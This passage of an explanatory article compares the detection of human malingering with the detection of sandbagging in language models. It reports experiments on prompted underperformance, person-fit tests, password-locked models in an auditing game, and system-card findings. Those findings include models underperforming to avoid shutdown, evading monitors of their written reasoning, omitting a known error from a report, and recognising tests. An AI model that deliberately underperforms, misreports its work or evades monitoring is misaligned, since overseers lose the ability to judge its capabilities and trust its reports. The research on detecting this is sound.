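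A hidden-state model can also fail to detect a liar who never changes her rule. If she lies on a random quarter of the trials throughout, fitting the model will give a single state with fairly weak sight, as it would for someone whose eyes really are weak. A tally-keeper does change his rule, but in response to his score, which the basic model does not include. An analyst could let the chance of switching depend on the running score, and a strong effect of the score would be more suspicious than the switches themselves.

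### Sorting people into groups

Latent-group models describe differences between people instead of between trials. *A Bayesian Latent Group Analysis for Detecting Poor Effort* (Ortega, Wagenmakers and colleagues, 2012) assumes that everyone tested belongs to either an honest group or a malingering group. The honest group's average success rate is above one half and above the malingerers' average. Individual rates vary around the group average, and each person's score depends on their own rate and on luck.

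The model also needs a prior describing what the analyst believes about the share of malingerers before seeing the data. Ortega and colleagues used a Beta(5,5) distribution, which is centred on 50 percent and puts a 95 percent probability on a share between about 21 and 79 percent. They repeated the analysis with the share fixed at 50, 40 and 30 percent. The model combines the prior with everybody's scores to calculate each person's probability of belonging to the malingering group.

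They tried this in two experiments with the same memory test, in which people saw 45 drawings and then had to pick each one from a pair. The first experiment used 22 students, and the second compared 12 stroke patients with 12 students who had received advice on how to feign. These students were warned against exaggerating and told that random answers would keep them at chance. The probabilities in the table were calculated with the Beta(5,5) prior.

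| Group | Scores out of 45 | Flagged as below chance | Probability of malingering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 honest students | 44–45 | 0 | below .01 |
| 10 students who feigned without advice | 6–35 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 12 stroke patients | 41–45 | 0 | .003–.104 |
| 12 students who feigned with advice | 23–37 | 0 | .94–1.00 |

The table omits two students who ignored the instruction to feign. Both scored 44, and the model gave each of them a probability below .01.

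The model classified everyone correctly, and changing the prior made little difference. A simple cut-off of fewer than 40 right answers would also have classified everyone correctly, because the honest and feigned scores did not overlap in either experiment. Ortega and colleagues acknowledge that their malingerers were relatively easy to identify, and expect accuracy to fall in larger samples.

The prior matters more for borderline scores. The coached student with 37 right answers had a .94 probability of malingering under the Beta(5,5) prior and .85 when the researchers fixed the share of malingerers at 30 percent. If only 10 percent were malingering, I estimate the probability would be about .6. Real rates vary this much. According to *Using behavior and eye-fixations to detect feigned memory impairment*, between one third and two thirds of patients who might receive a disability payment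 produce invalid results, compared with less than one tenth of low-functioning parents in child-protection cases, who want to do well.

The model can't separate intent from inattention or real impairment, because its only information about a person is the score. One coached student got 30 right and had a probability of malingering of 1.00. An honest patient with severe memory loss and the same score would get practically the same result. A feigner who scored 42, as two of the stroke patients did, would be put in the honest group. The model's "malingering group" is the group with lower scores, and *Performance Validity Test Failure in the Clinical Population* notes that a lack of engagement, like malingering, can invalidate a test.

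Feigning may not divide people into two groups. An analysis of three validity tests taken by 527 adults seeking compensation found that feigning varied by degree rather than by type. A model that allows only two groups has to split such a continuum at some point. Morin and Axelrod (2017), in *Use of Latent Class Analysis to define groups*, found that a model with four groups best fitted the data from 680 clinical evaluations. They had included measures of mood and cognition as well as validity, so their groups reflected more than effort.

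### Telling the model what faking looks like

Seitz, Alagöz and Meiser (2025), in *Disentangling Qualitatively Different Faking Strategies in High-Stakes Personality Assessments*, analysed personality tests from 6,877 people who had applied to a bank, a police department or an insurance company in Germany. A separate group of volunteers rated how desirable each possible answer would be for someone who wanted the job, which gave the model independent information about faking. The model sorted applicants into three classes, according to whether their answers depended on their personality, on desirability, or on both.

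In the three samples, 27 to 44 percent of applicants answered only according to their personality, 9 to 16 percent considered only desirability, and 47 to 57 percent mixed the two. Seitz and colleagues then applied the model to 306 people who had taken the same test for career advice and had little reason to fake. It put 81 percent of them in the class that answered only according to personality and fewer than 1 percent in the class that considered only desirability. This is good evidence that the classes are related to faking, although nobody knew which applicants had faked. Seitz and colleagues warn that if a model has no prior description of faking, the classes it finds may reflect some other habit of answering.

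Questionnaires can also separate faking from carelessness, because a faker has to read the questions. Someone who marks "agree" all the way down the page will claim to be both tidy and messy. An applicant who wants to look tidy will contradict himself less. In the simulations in *Understanding when mixture models effectively identify careless responding*, items worded in both directions helped the model estimate the share of careless people. Without them, it needed at least ten varied items to do this well, and about twenty to classify individuals correctly. *A Beta Mixture Model for Careless Respondent Detection* also tests its model on simulated questionnaires with half the items negatively worded.

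A near-chance score on a test of ability gives no such clue. *Determining the degree of randomness in multiple-choice question distractors* (2026) found that disengaged students taking a low-stakes test could produce answers statistically indistinguishable from random guessing. The proposed remedy is to add measures of behaviour or engagement, since a model based only on the answers can lead to wrong conclusions about the state of mind behind them.

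### What a good fit says about knowledge

A good fit means that the person could have produced these answers as the model describes. It supports a conclusion about knowledge only to the extent that other explanations fit worse. The woman who denied a quarter of the bright flashes had an estimated true d′ of 2, assuming she lied equally often about the faint ones. If she lied more or less often about those, a different true d′ would fit her answers just as well. Apart from sampling error, the only conclusion that holds whatever her lie rate is that her true d′ was at least 0.88.

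A bad fit can be more informative. In *Model-Based Person Fit Statistics Applied to the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale IV*, Block, Reise and colleagues (2025) propose flagging people whose scores across the parts of an intelligence test don't follow the pattern its statistical model expects. This could expose a feigner who fails an unlikely combination of tasks, but not one who lowers all her scores in a realistic pattern. It might also flag an honest patient whose unusual injury produces an unlikely combination of scores.

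The best test of a model of lying would be whether it can predict answers it hasn't seen. Researchers could fit the model to the answers volunteers give while feigning, use it to estimate each volunteer's true d′, and compare that estimate with the d′ measured when the same volunteer answers honestly. If the two matched across many people and several kinds of instruction, we would have reason to trust the model with similar feigners. Applying it to a claimant would still require assuming that she lies the way the volunteers did.

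## Language models that underperform on purpose

A person who gives both honest and feigned answers in a study may tire, improve with practice or remember the questions. Language models avoid most of these problems. A researcher can ask a model 2,000 questions, then ask them all again with an instruction to do badly. The model learns nothing between the two sessions, so its true ability stays the same and any difference in its answers comes from the change in instructions.

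Interest in such tests grew after 2024, when van der Weij and colleagues defined sandbagging as strategic underperformance on an evaluation. According to *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026), they showed that leading models of the time could underperform when a prompt suggested that a high score would have bad consequences, such as a shutdown. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) keeps their definition and separates two forms. In one, researchers instruct or train a model to hide an ability so that they can study the effect. In the other, the underperformance arises from the model's own learned objectives. Most experiments use the first form, so they resemble the studies of volunteers more than the cases of real claimants.

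### What the assumptions mean for a model

In the lamp test, the evidence varies from trial to trial even when the flash is the same. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance affects its choice. At temperature 0, however, it always picks the most probable word, so the same prompt should produce the same answer every time. Any variation then comes from differences between the questions, and the examiner learns no more from asking one question a hundred times than from asking it once.

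A man who scores between 48 and 52 out of 100 in each of ten sessions reveals that he is misreporting, because his scores are too steady. But a model at temperature 0 will repeat its exact score on the same questions whether or not it is honest, so its steadiness is not evidence of misreporting. The examiner needs new questions for each session.

In practice, models that companies host online are less consistent than this. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) used temperature 0 for their main data. When they repeatedly collected answers from the same hosted models, the results changed on a median of 2.8 percent of items on one benchmark and 25 percent on another, where a small change in wording could alter the automatic grade.

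Trial independence is easier to guarantee for a model than for a person. An ordinary language model remembers only the text in front of it, called its context. If the examiner puts each question in a fresh context, the model can't count its right answers or recall which questions it missed. It could still aim for a certain long-run score by using some feature of each question to decide whether to answer correctly, but it couldn't adjust its total near the end, as the man with the pension could. It also couldn't keep the running total in Dyer and colleagues' survival-bandit model.

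A long session restores this memory, and so can the prompt. *Propensities Please* (2026) describes a test in which the model is told, in a note before the question, that it has answered 10 questions correctly and that models with more than 10 right answers will have a dangerous ability removed. The model is then in the position of the man who has 60 right after 99 trials, even if the examiner has erased everything else. Models can also keep notes for themselves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a task with several sessions in which the model could write notes for its later sessions.

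### Three small models told to do badly

Below-chance scores have exposed some human feigners, and in *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) tested whether they would expose language models too. The preregistered pilot used three small models: Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B, Meta's Llama-3-8B and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. Each model answered 500 questions in each of four subjects (physics, law, psychology and economics) under four kinds of instruction, for a total of 24,000 trials across the three models. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a graduate-level multiple-choice test. Each had ten options, labelled A to J, so a guesser would get 10 percent right.

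The models were tested with four kinds of instruction. They ran at temperature 0, with a fresh context for each question, and had to answer with a single letter and no reasoning. One instruction asked for ordinary, honest answers. Another told the model to "deliberately underperform on this evaluation" and to act like a much weaker model. A third warned that the stakes were high and that examiners would look closely for errors, but did not ask for underperformance. The fourth came in three versions, one of which told the model to pick the answer least likely to be correct.

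The table shows the share of right answers, averaged over the four subjects.

| Model | Honest | Told to underperform | Told to pick the least likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | .45 | .43 | .06 |
| Llama-3-8B | .40 | .26 | .21 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | .42 | .39 | .05 |

The plan required at least 3 of the 12 combinations of model and subject to fall significantly below chance when the models were told to underperform. None did. The lowest score was Llama's .156 in law, well above .10.

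The test would have missed some forms of avoidance. To allow for 12 comparisons, Cacioli set a strict threshold of about 29 or fewer correct answers out of 500, when a guesser would average 50. Suppose a model finds the answer it rates highest and then picks at random from the other nine. If its honest score is p, its new score is (1 − p)/9. Qwen's honest score in law was .30, so it would get about 39 right, which is too many to meet the threshold. In economics, where its honest score was .55, it would get about 25 right. So the test had a reasonable chance of detecting this strategy in psychology and economics, where all three models were fairly good, but not in physics or law. This doesn't change the conclusion, because every score was above chance.

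Qwen and Phi gave the same letter as in the honest condition on 61 to 89 percent of the questions, depending on the subject. Llama's answers changed far more, and it missed 35 to 70 percent of the questions it had answered correctly in the honest condition. But this was largely because it favoured the letters E and F, which made up 58 percent of its answers.

The instruction to pick the least likely answer reversed the pattern across models. Qwen's accuracy fell to .024 in economics and Phi's to .030 in two subjects, while Llama's never fell below chance. Cacioli reports that the low scores would survive the correction for multiple tests. But each score rests on only about 167 questions, and only four of the eight scores for Qwen and Phi meet the pilot's own threshold. Pooled across the four subjects, both models' accuracy is clearly below chance.

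A below-chance score is also weaker evidence of knowledge with ten options than with two. On a two-choice test, someone who is right 2.4 percent of the time could get 97.6 percent right by reversing every answer. With ten options, a wrong answer rules out only one, and guessing among the other nine would give an accuracy of (1 − .024)/9, or about .108. A model could therefore produce Qwen's score in economics by spotting one absurd option per question, without knowing anything about which of the others was right. We know Qwen could do much better only because its honest score was .546.

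### Rotating the options

Llama may have chosen E and F so often because the question writers tended to put tempting wrong answers there. The pilot couldn't rule this out, since it always showed the options in their original order. Cacioli (2026) tested the explanation in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, using the same three models and 2,000 questions. On half of the trials, Cacioli shifted all ten options by a random number of places, moving those at the end back to the start. A model that chose answers by their content would follow them to their new positions, while one that chose by letter would keep picking the same letters.

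When Llama was told to underperform, its overall distribution of letter choices stayed about the same after the answer options were rotated. It chose E on 51.2 percent of the questions in the original order and 49.9 percent after rotation. Its accuracy depended heavily on the position of the right answer. After rotation, it got 72.1 percent right when the answer was at E, about 33 percent at F, 34 percent at G, and 4.3 percent at A. Its accuracy at E was almost twice the 38 percent it averaged when answering honestly.

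The 72.1 percent also shows that the model was still using the questions to some extent. If it had chosen E about half the time regardless of the content, it would have been right only about half the time when E was correct. If we treat each choice of E as a "yes", the hit rate is .721. E was the right answer on about a tenth of the questions, so the false-alarm rate is about .47 and d′ is about 0.65. The same calculation gives a d′ of about 0.6 for F and 0.8 for G. For an honest Llama, which used the letters fairly evenly, d′ would be about 1.2.

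Ordinary response bias therefore explains part of the result. The model chose E on very little evidence and A only on a great deal, which lowers the number of right answers without reversing any of them. On this rough calculation, its sensitivity also fell by a third to a half, which bias alone would not cause.

Cacioli had planned a stricter test, which compared the model's two answers to each question. It would have confirmed the letter explanation only if the model repeated its letter after rotation on more than half of the questions. The model repeated its letter on 37.3 percent, followed the content to its new place on 19.7 percent, and did neither on the remaining 43 percent. The result was ambiguous by the registered criterion. A model that picked letters at random with Llama's frequencies would repeat a letter about 31 percent of the time, so 37.3 percent isn't strong evidence that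 Llama had a fixed letter for each question. Llama seems to have loosely preferred E, F and G across its answers as a whole.

Some findings from the pilot did not replicate. Phi favoured J in the pilot but not in the follow-up. Llama chose E on 31.8 percent of the questions in the pilot and 51.2 percent in the follow-up, although both used the same questions in the same order. At temperature 0, an identical set-up should have given identical answers, so some detail of the prompt or the software probably differed. Small models' strategies may be quite sensitive to such details.

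Llama's behaviour suggests that a model can underperform deliberately without using the right answer. Clinical testers look for below-chance scores because they expect some feigners to work out the answer and avoid it. A responder can also rely less on its evidence and more on something irrelevant, such as an option's letter, which lowers its score towards chance but no further. An examiner who counted how often Llama chose each letter would have noticed the change at once. But that method needs an honest session or some other baseline, and nobody yet knows how often other demanding instructions would cause a similar preference in a model that was not underperforming.

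### An instruction with two steps

If "underperform" is too vague for a small model, a more exact instruction might produce real avoidance. Cacioli (2026), in *Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation*, gave six instructions to Llama-3-8B and its successor Llama-3.1-8B, using the same 2,000 questions. The vaguest instruction only lowered Llama-3-8B's score from 38.4 to 29.9 percent. The table shows that model's results for the other five.

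| Instruction | Right answers | Share of answers on the favourite letter |
|---|---|---|
| Answer honestly | 38.4% | 14.4% |
| Underperform | 21.7% | 49.6% |
| Imitate a weaker model | 14.2% | 53.3% |
| Invert the answer | 13.5% | 32.7% |
| Find the right answer, then choose a different one | 9.9% | 99.9% |
| Pick the least likely answer | 16.9% | 35.5% |

The most exact instruction told the models to find the right answer and then choose a different one. Given this instruction, Llama-3-8B chose option I on almost every question, and Llama-3.1-8B did so on 87.4 percent of them. Both models also chose I every time when the prompt described the answer format but contained no question. Llama-3-8B's score of 9.9 percent reflects how often I was the right answer, and an examiner who saw only that score would think the model was guessing.

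Cacioli also checked whether the models still did better on easy questions. Each model had answered each question honestly only once, so an "easy" question was one that the model had got right when honest. Under the plain instruction to underperform, both models remained more likely to get these questions right, with correlations of about .37, even though half or more of their answers were the same letter. This agrees with the d′ calculated from the rotated options. The relationship practically disappeared in the two-step condition, which makes that condition the clearest case of a model underperforming without using the answer.

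A model that recognised right answers and avoided them would do worst on the easy questions, as some human feigners do in tests that mix easy and hard items. Neither Llama model did this to any meaningful extent under any of the six instructions. The older model came closest in the two-step condition, where it showed a very slight tendency in that direction, with a correlation of .07.

These models had to answer with one letter, without reasoning in writing first. A model that can write out its reasoning could complete the two steps one after the other. The experiment tested only one two-step instruction, so either the number of steps or something else about the wording may have caused the collapse.

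### Answers that do not fit one another

An examiner can also look for patterns across many questions of known difficulty, as Block and colleagues proposed for intelligence tests. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected answers from up to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items in total, and fitted a standard model from educational testing to each benchmark:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

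Here θ is the language model's level on whatever the benchmark measures, b is the difficulty of the item, and a is how sharply the item separates models with θ above b from models with θ below b. When θ equals b, the chance of passing is one half.

Suppose a model with θ = 0 is given an easy item (b = −2) and a hard one (b = 2), both with a = 1. It has an 88 percent chance of passing the easy item and a 12 percent chance of passing the hard one. Passing only the easy item is about 55 times as likely as passing only the hard one, although both results give the same total score. A person-fit statistic extends this comparison to the whole test. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used one called l_z, which is the log-probability of the observed answers minus its expected value at the estimated θ, divided by its standard deviation. A strongly negative value means that the pattern of passes and failures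 is unlikely for that θ.

The researchers used 196 items from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests on which a refusal counts as a pass. A system prompt told the model that it was under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible. Calling this "sandbagging" is unusual, since the models raised their scores by acting more safely than they normally do and did not hide any knowledge. The instruction applied to every item in some runs, and in others only to the kind of harm on which the model was weakest or only when a certain phrase appeared. The researchers flagged a run if its l_z was −0.87 or lower, a cut-off that also flags 10 percent of 171 models answering normally.

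| When the model acted cautiously | Runs flagged by person-fit |
|---|---|
| Only in its weakest category | 28 of 31 |
| Only when a phrase appeared | 29 of 30 |
| On every item | 11 of 31 |

The test flagged 11 uniform runs, 7 of which came from prompts that offered an incentive. With the other two kinds of prompt, it flagged 4 of 21 uniform runs (19 percent), not much above the false-alarm rate. A model that is more cautious on every item passes the same items as a naturally more cautious model would, so its answers are consistent with one another.

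To catch uniform changes, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared each model with its own earlier results. They re-estimated θ from a 40-item test and flagged the run if θ had changed by more than the smallest difference such a test could reliably detect. Acting cautiously on every item raised θ by a median of 1.69, enough to turn a 50 percent chance of refusing into about 84 percent. This ability-shift test flagged 84 percent of the uniform runs. Selective caution moved θ by only about 0.24 to 0.35, so the two tests complement each other. Together they detected 94 to 97 percent of the runs in each group. Using both tests gives a model two chances to be flagged, so the combined false-alarm rate must be at least 10 percent.

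The ability-shift test works only if the model answered honestly when its ability was first estimated and its true ability hasn't changed since. A new model has no earlier estimate, and the period before its first release is when a developer most needs to know whether it is sandbagging. The formulas apply equally well to a model that fails knowledge questions on purpose, but the experiment did not test one. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say their results don't show whether these tests would detect a model trained to evade them.

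### An auditing game

In a harder test for human testers, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team of researchers prepared five language models, and a second team had to identify which two underperformed on at least one test and which three were benign. The underperforming models were "password-locked", meaning that they did badly unless the prompt contained a particular password. With the password, each had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on some test, which showed that it had the hidden ability, just as an honest session shows what human volunteers can do.

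In the first phase, the testers had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. They identified one of the two underperforming models, missed the other, and wrongly flagged all three benign ones. Judging models by their outputs proved unreliable. Measurements of internal activity were more useful and correctly indicated deception in one model, but they also produced false alarms.

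In the second phase, the testers had 80 more person-hours and could also train the models. They found the underperforming model they had missed, but still got only two of the five right, when guessing by coin toss would average two and a half.

After fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration of a task, the underperforming models returned to their full performance on it. But the same training sometimes improved the benign models too, perhaps because it showed them what kind of answer the test required, so an improvement after training does not prove that a model was holding back.

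A developer who needs to know how dangerous a model is can train it on a few demonstrations and measure what it can do afterwards, without working out why it did worse before. Taylor and colleagues recommend this as a short-term measure, but warn that password-locked models may be easier to restore than models that underperform because of goals of their own. Both of their underperforming models came from the same base model, Llama-3.3-70B. With so few models and only one team of testers, their game can't give reliable detection rates.

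### What developers report about frontier models

The most capable models may underperform differently from small ones. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises a 2025 study in which researchers measured models' normal scores on a knowledge test, then asked them to score at specific levels of accuracy. Models that were better at reasoning and following instructions were more susceptible to these requests, and several commercial models showed a strong effect. If that is right, Qwen and Phi's minimal response to an instruction to underperform is weak evidence about larger models.

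A model's stated intentions can also differ from its performance. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* used prompts that pushed models to treat their situation as an evaluation, and found that this increased underperformance. On programming tasks, however, models wrote in their reasoning that they would underperform and then produced correct code. An examiner who relied on the reasoning would have counted these correct answers as sandbagging.

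Anthropic looks for sandbagging partly by reading transcripts. Before releasing Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, it audited 850 transcripts from tests of dangerous capabilities: 500 related to chemical and biological weapons, 200 to hacking and 150 to AI research. Another language model graded each transcript for signs of sandbagging or general strangeness, and 18 scored above the lowest grade. In 16 of those, the tested model found a way to get more points but did not use it, on the grounds that this would be cheating or would defeat the purpose of the task. Anthropic concluded that it had generally seen no sandbagging that would have affected the results.

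Those 16 cases are a problem for definitions of sandbagging based on scores alone. The model deliberately scored lower than it could have, but the examiner would have learned less about its real ability from a higher score.

Finding no sandbagging in 850 transcripts would put its rate below about 0.35 percent, with 95 percent confidence, if the grader never missed a case. If the grader caught only half the cases, the limit would be about 0.7 percent, and if it caught almost none, the audit would give no useful limit. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2*, a commentary on a similar audit of an earlier model, objects that the method depends on a model stating its plan to underperform in its visible reasoning. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* adds that the evaluators are largely from the same model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

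Anthropic's own work gives the first objection some support. Its researchers used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into short phrases. In one task, an early version of Claude Opus 5 checked expenses and counted the same receipt twice. It planned in its visible reasoning to mention the overlap, but left this out of its final report. At the same point, the tool produced the phrase "maybe the grader is lenient", although neither the prompt nor the visible text mentioned a grader. The phrases are a model's interpretation and may be wrong, but they suggest that reading transcripts can miss something relevant. The UK AI Security Institute, which tested the same model for other kinds of misbehaviour, cautions that models can tell its tests from real use when asked, and may act on the difference without mentioning it.

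OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra can underperform on evaluations without being detected by the systems that monitor its written reasoning. This finding comes largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, so it doesn't show how likely Astra is to do this without instruction. The news outlet Transformer quotes the card on covert sandbagging: "we would likely be unable to catch it". It also quotes Apollo, an outside group that evaluated Astra, as saying that the model recognised tests so often that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

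Small models instructed to underperform are therefore only a limited guide to how frontier models would behave. They show that a responder can underperform on purpose and still score above chance, but not which strategy a model with room to reason would use. Cacioli expects that more sophisticated models may choose their wrong answers by content, in which case counting answer letters would reveal nothing. Because the experimenters told each model to underperform, the experiments also give no estimate of how often a model would do so without being told.

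Many evaluations of frontier models use open-ended tasks, such as breaking into a computer system, where a guesser would almost always fail. Because chance performance is already close to zero, a model that fails every task on purpose gets the same score as one that lacks the ability. Evaluators can't look for a below-chance score, so they need other evidence, such as the model's performance after training on a correct demonstration.
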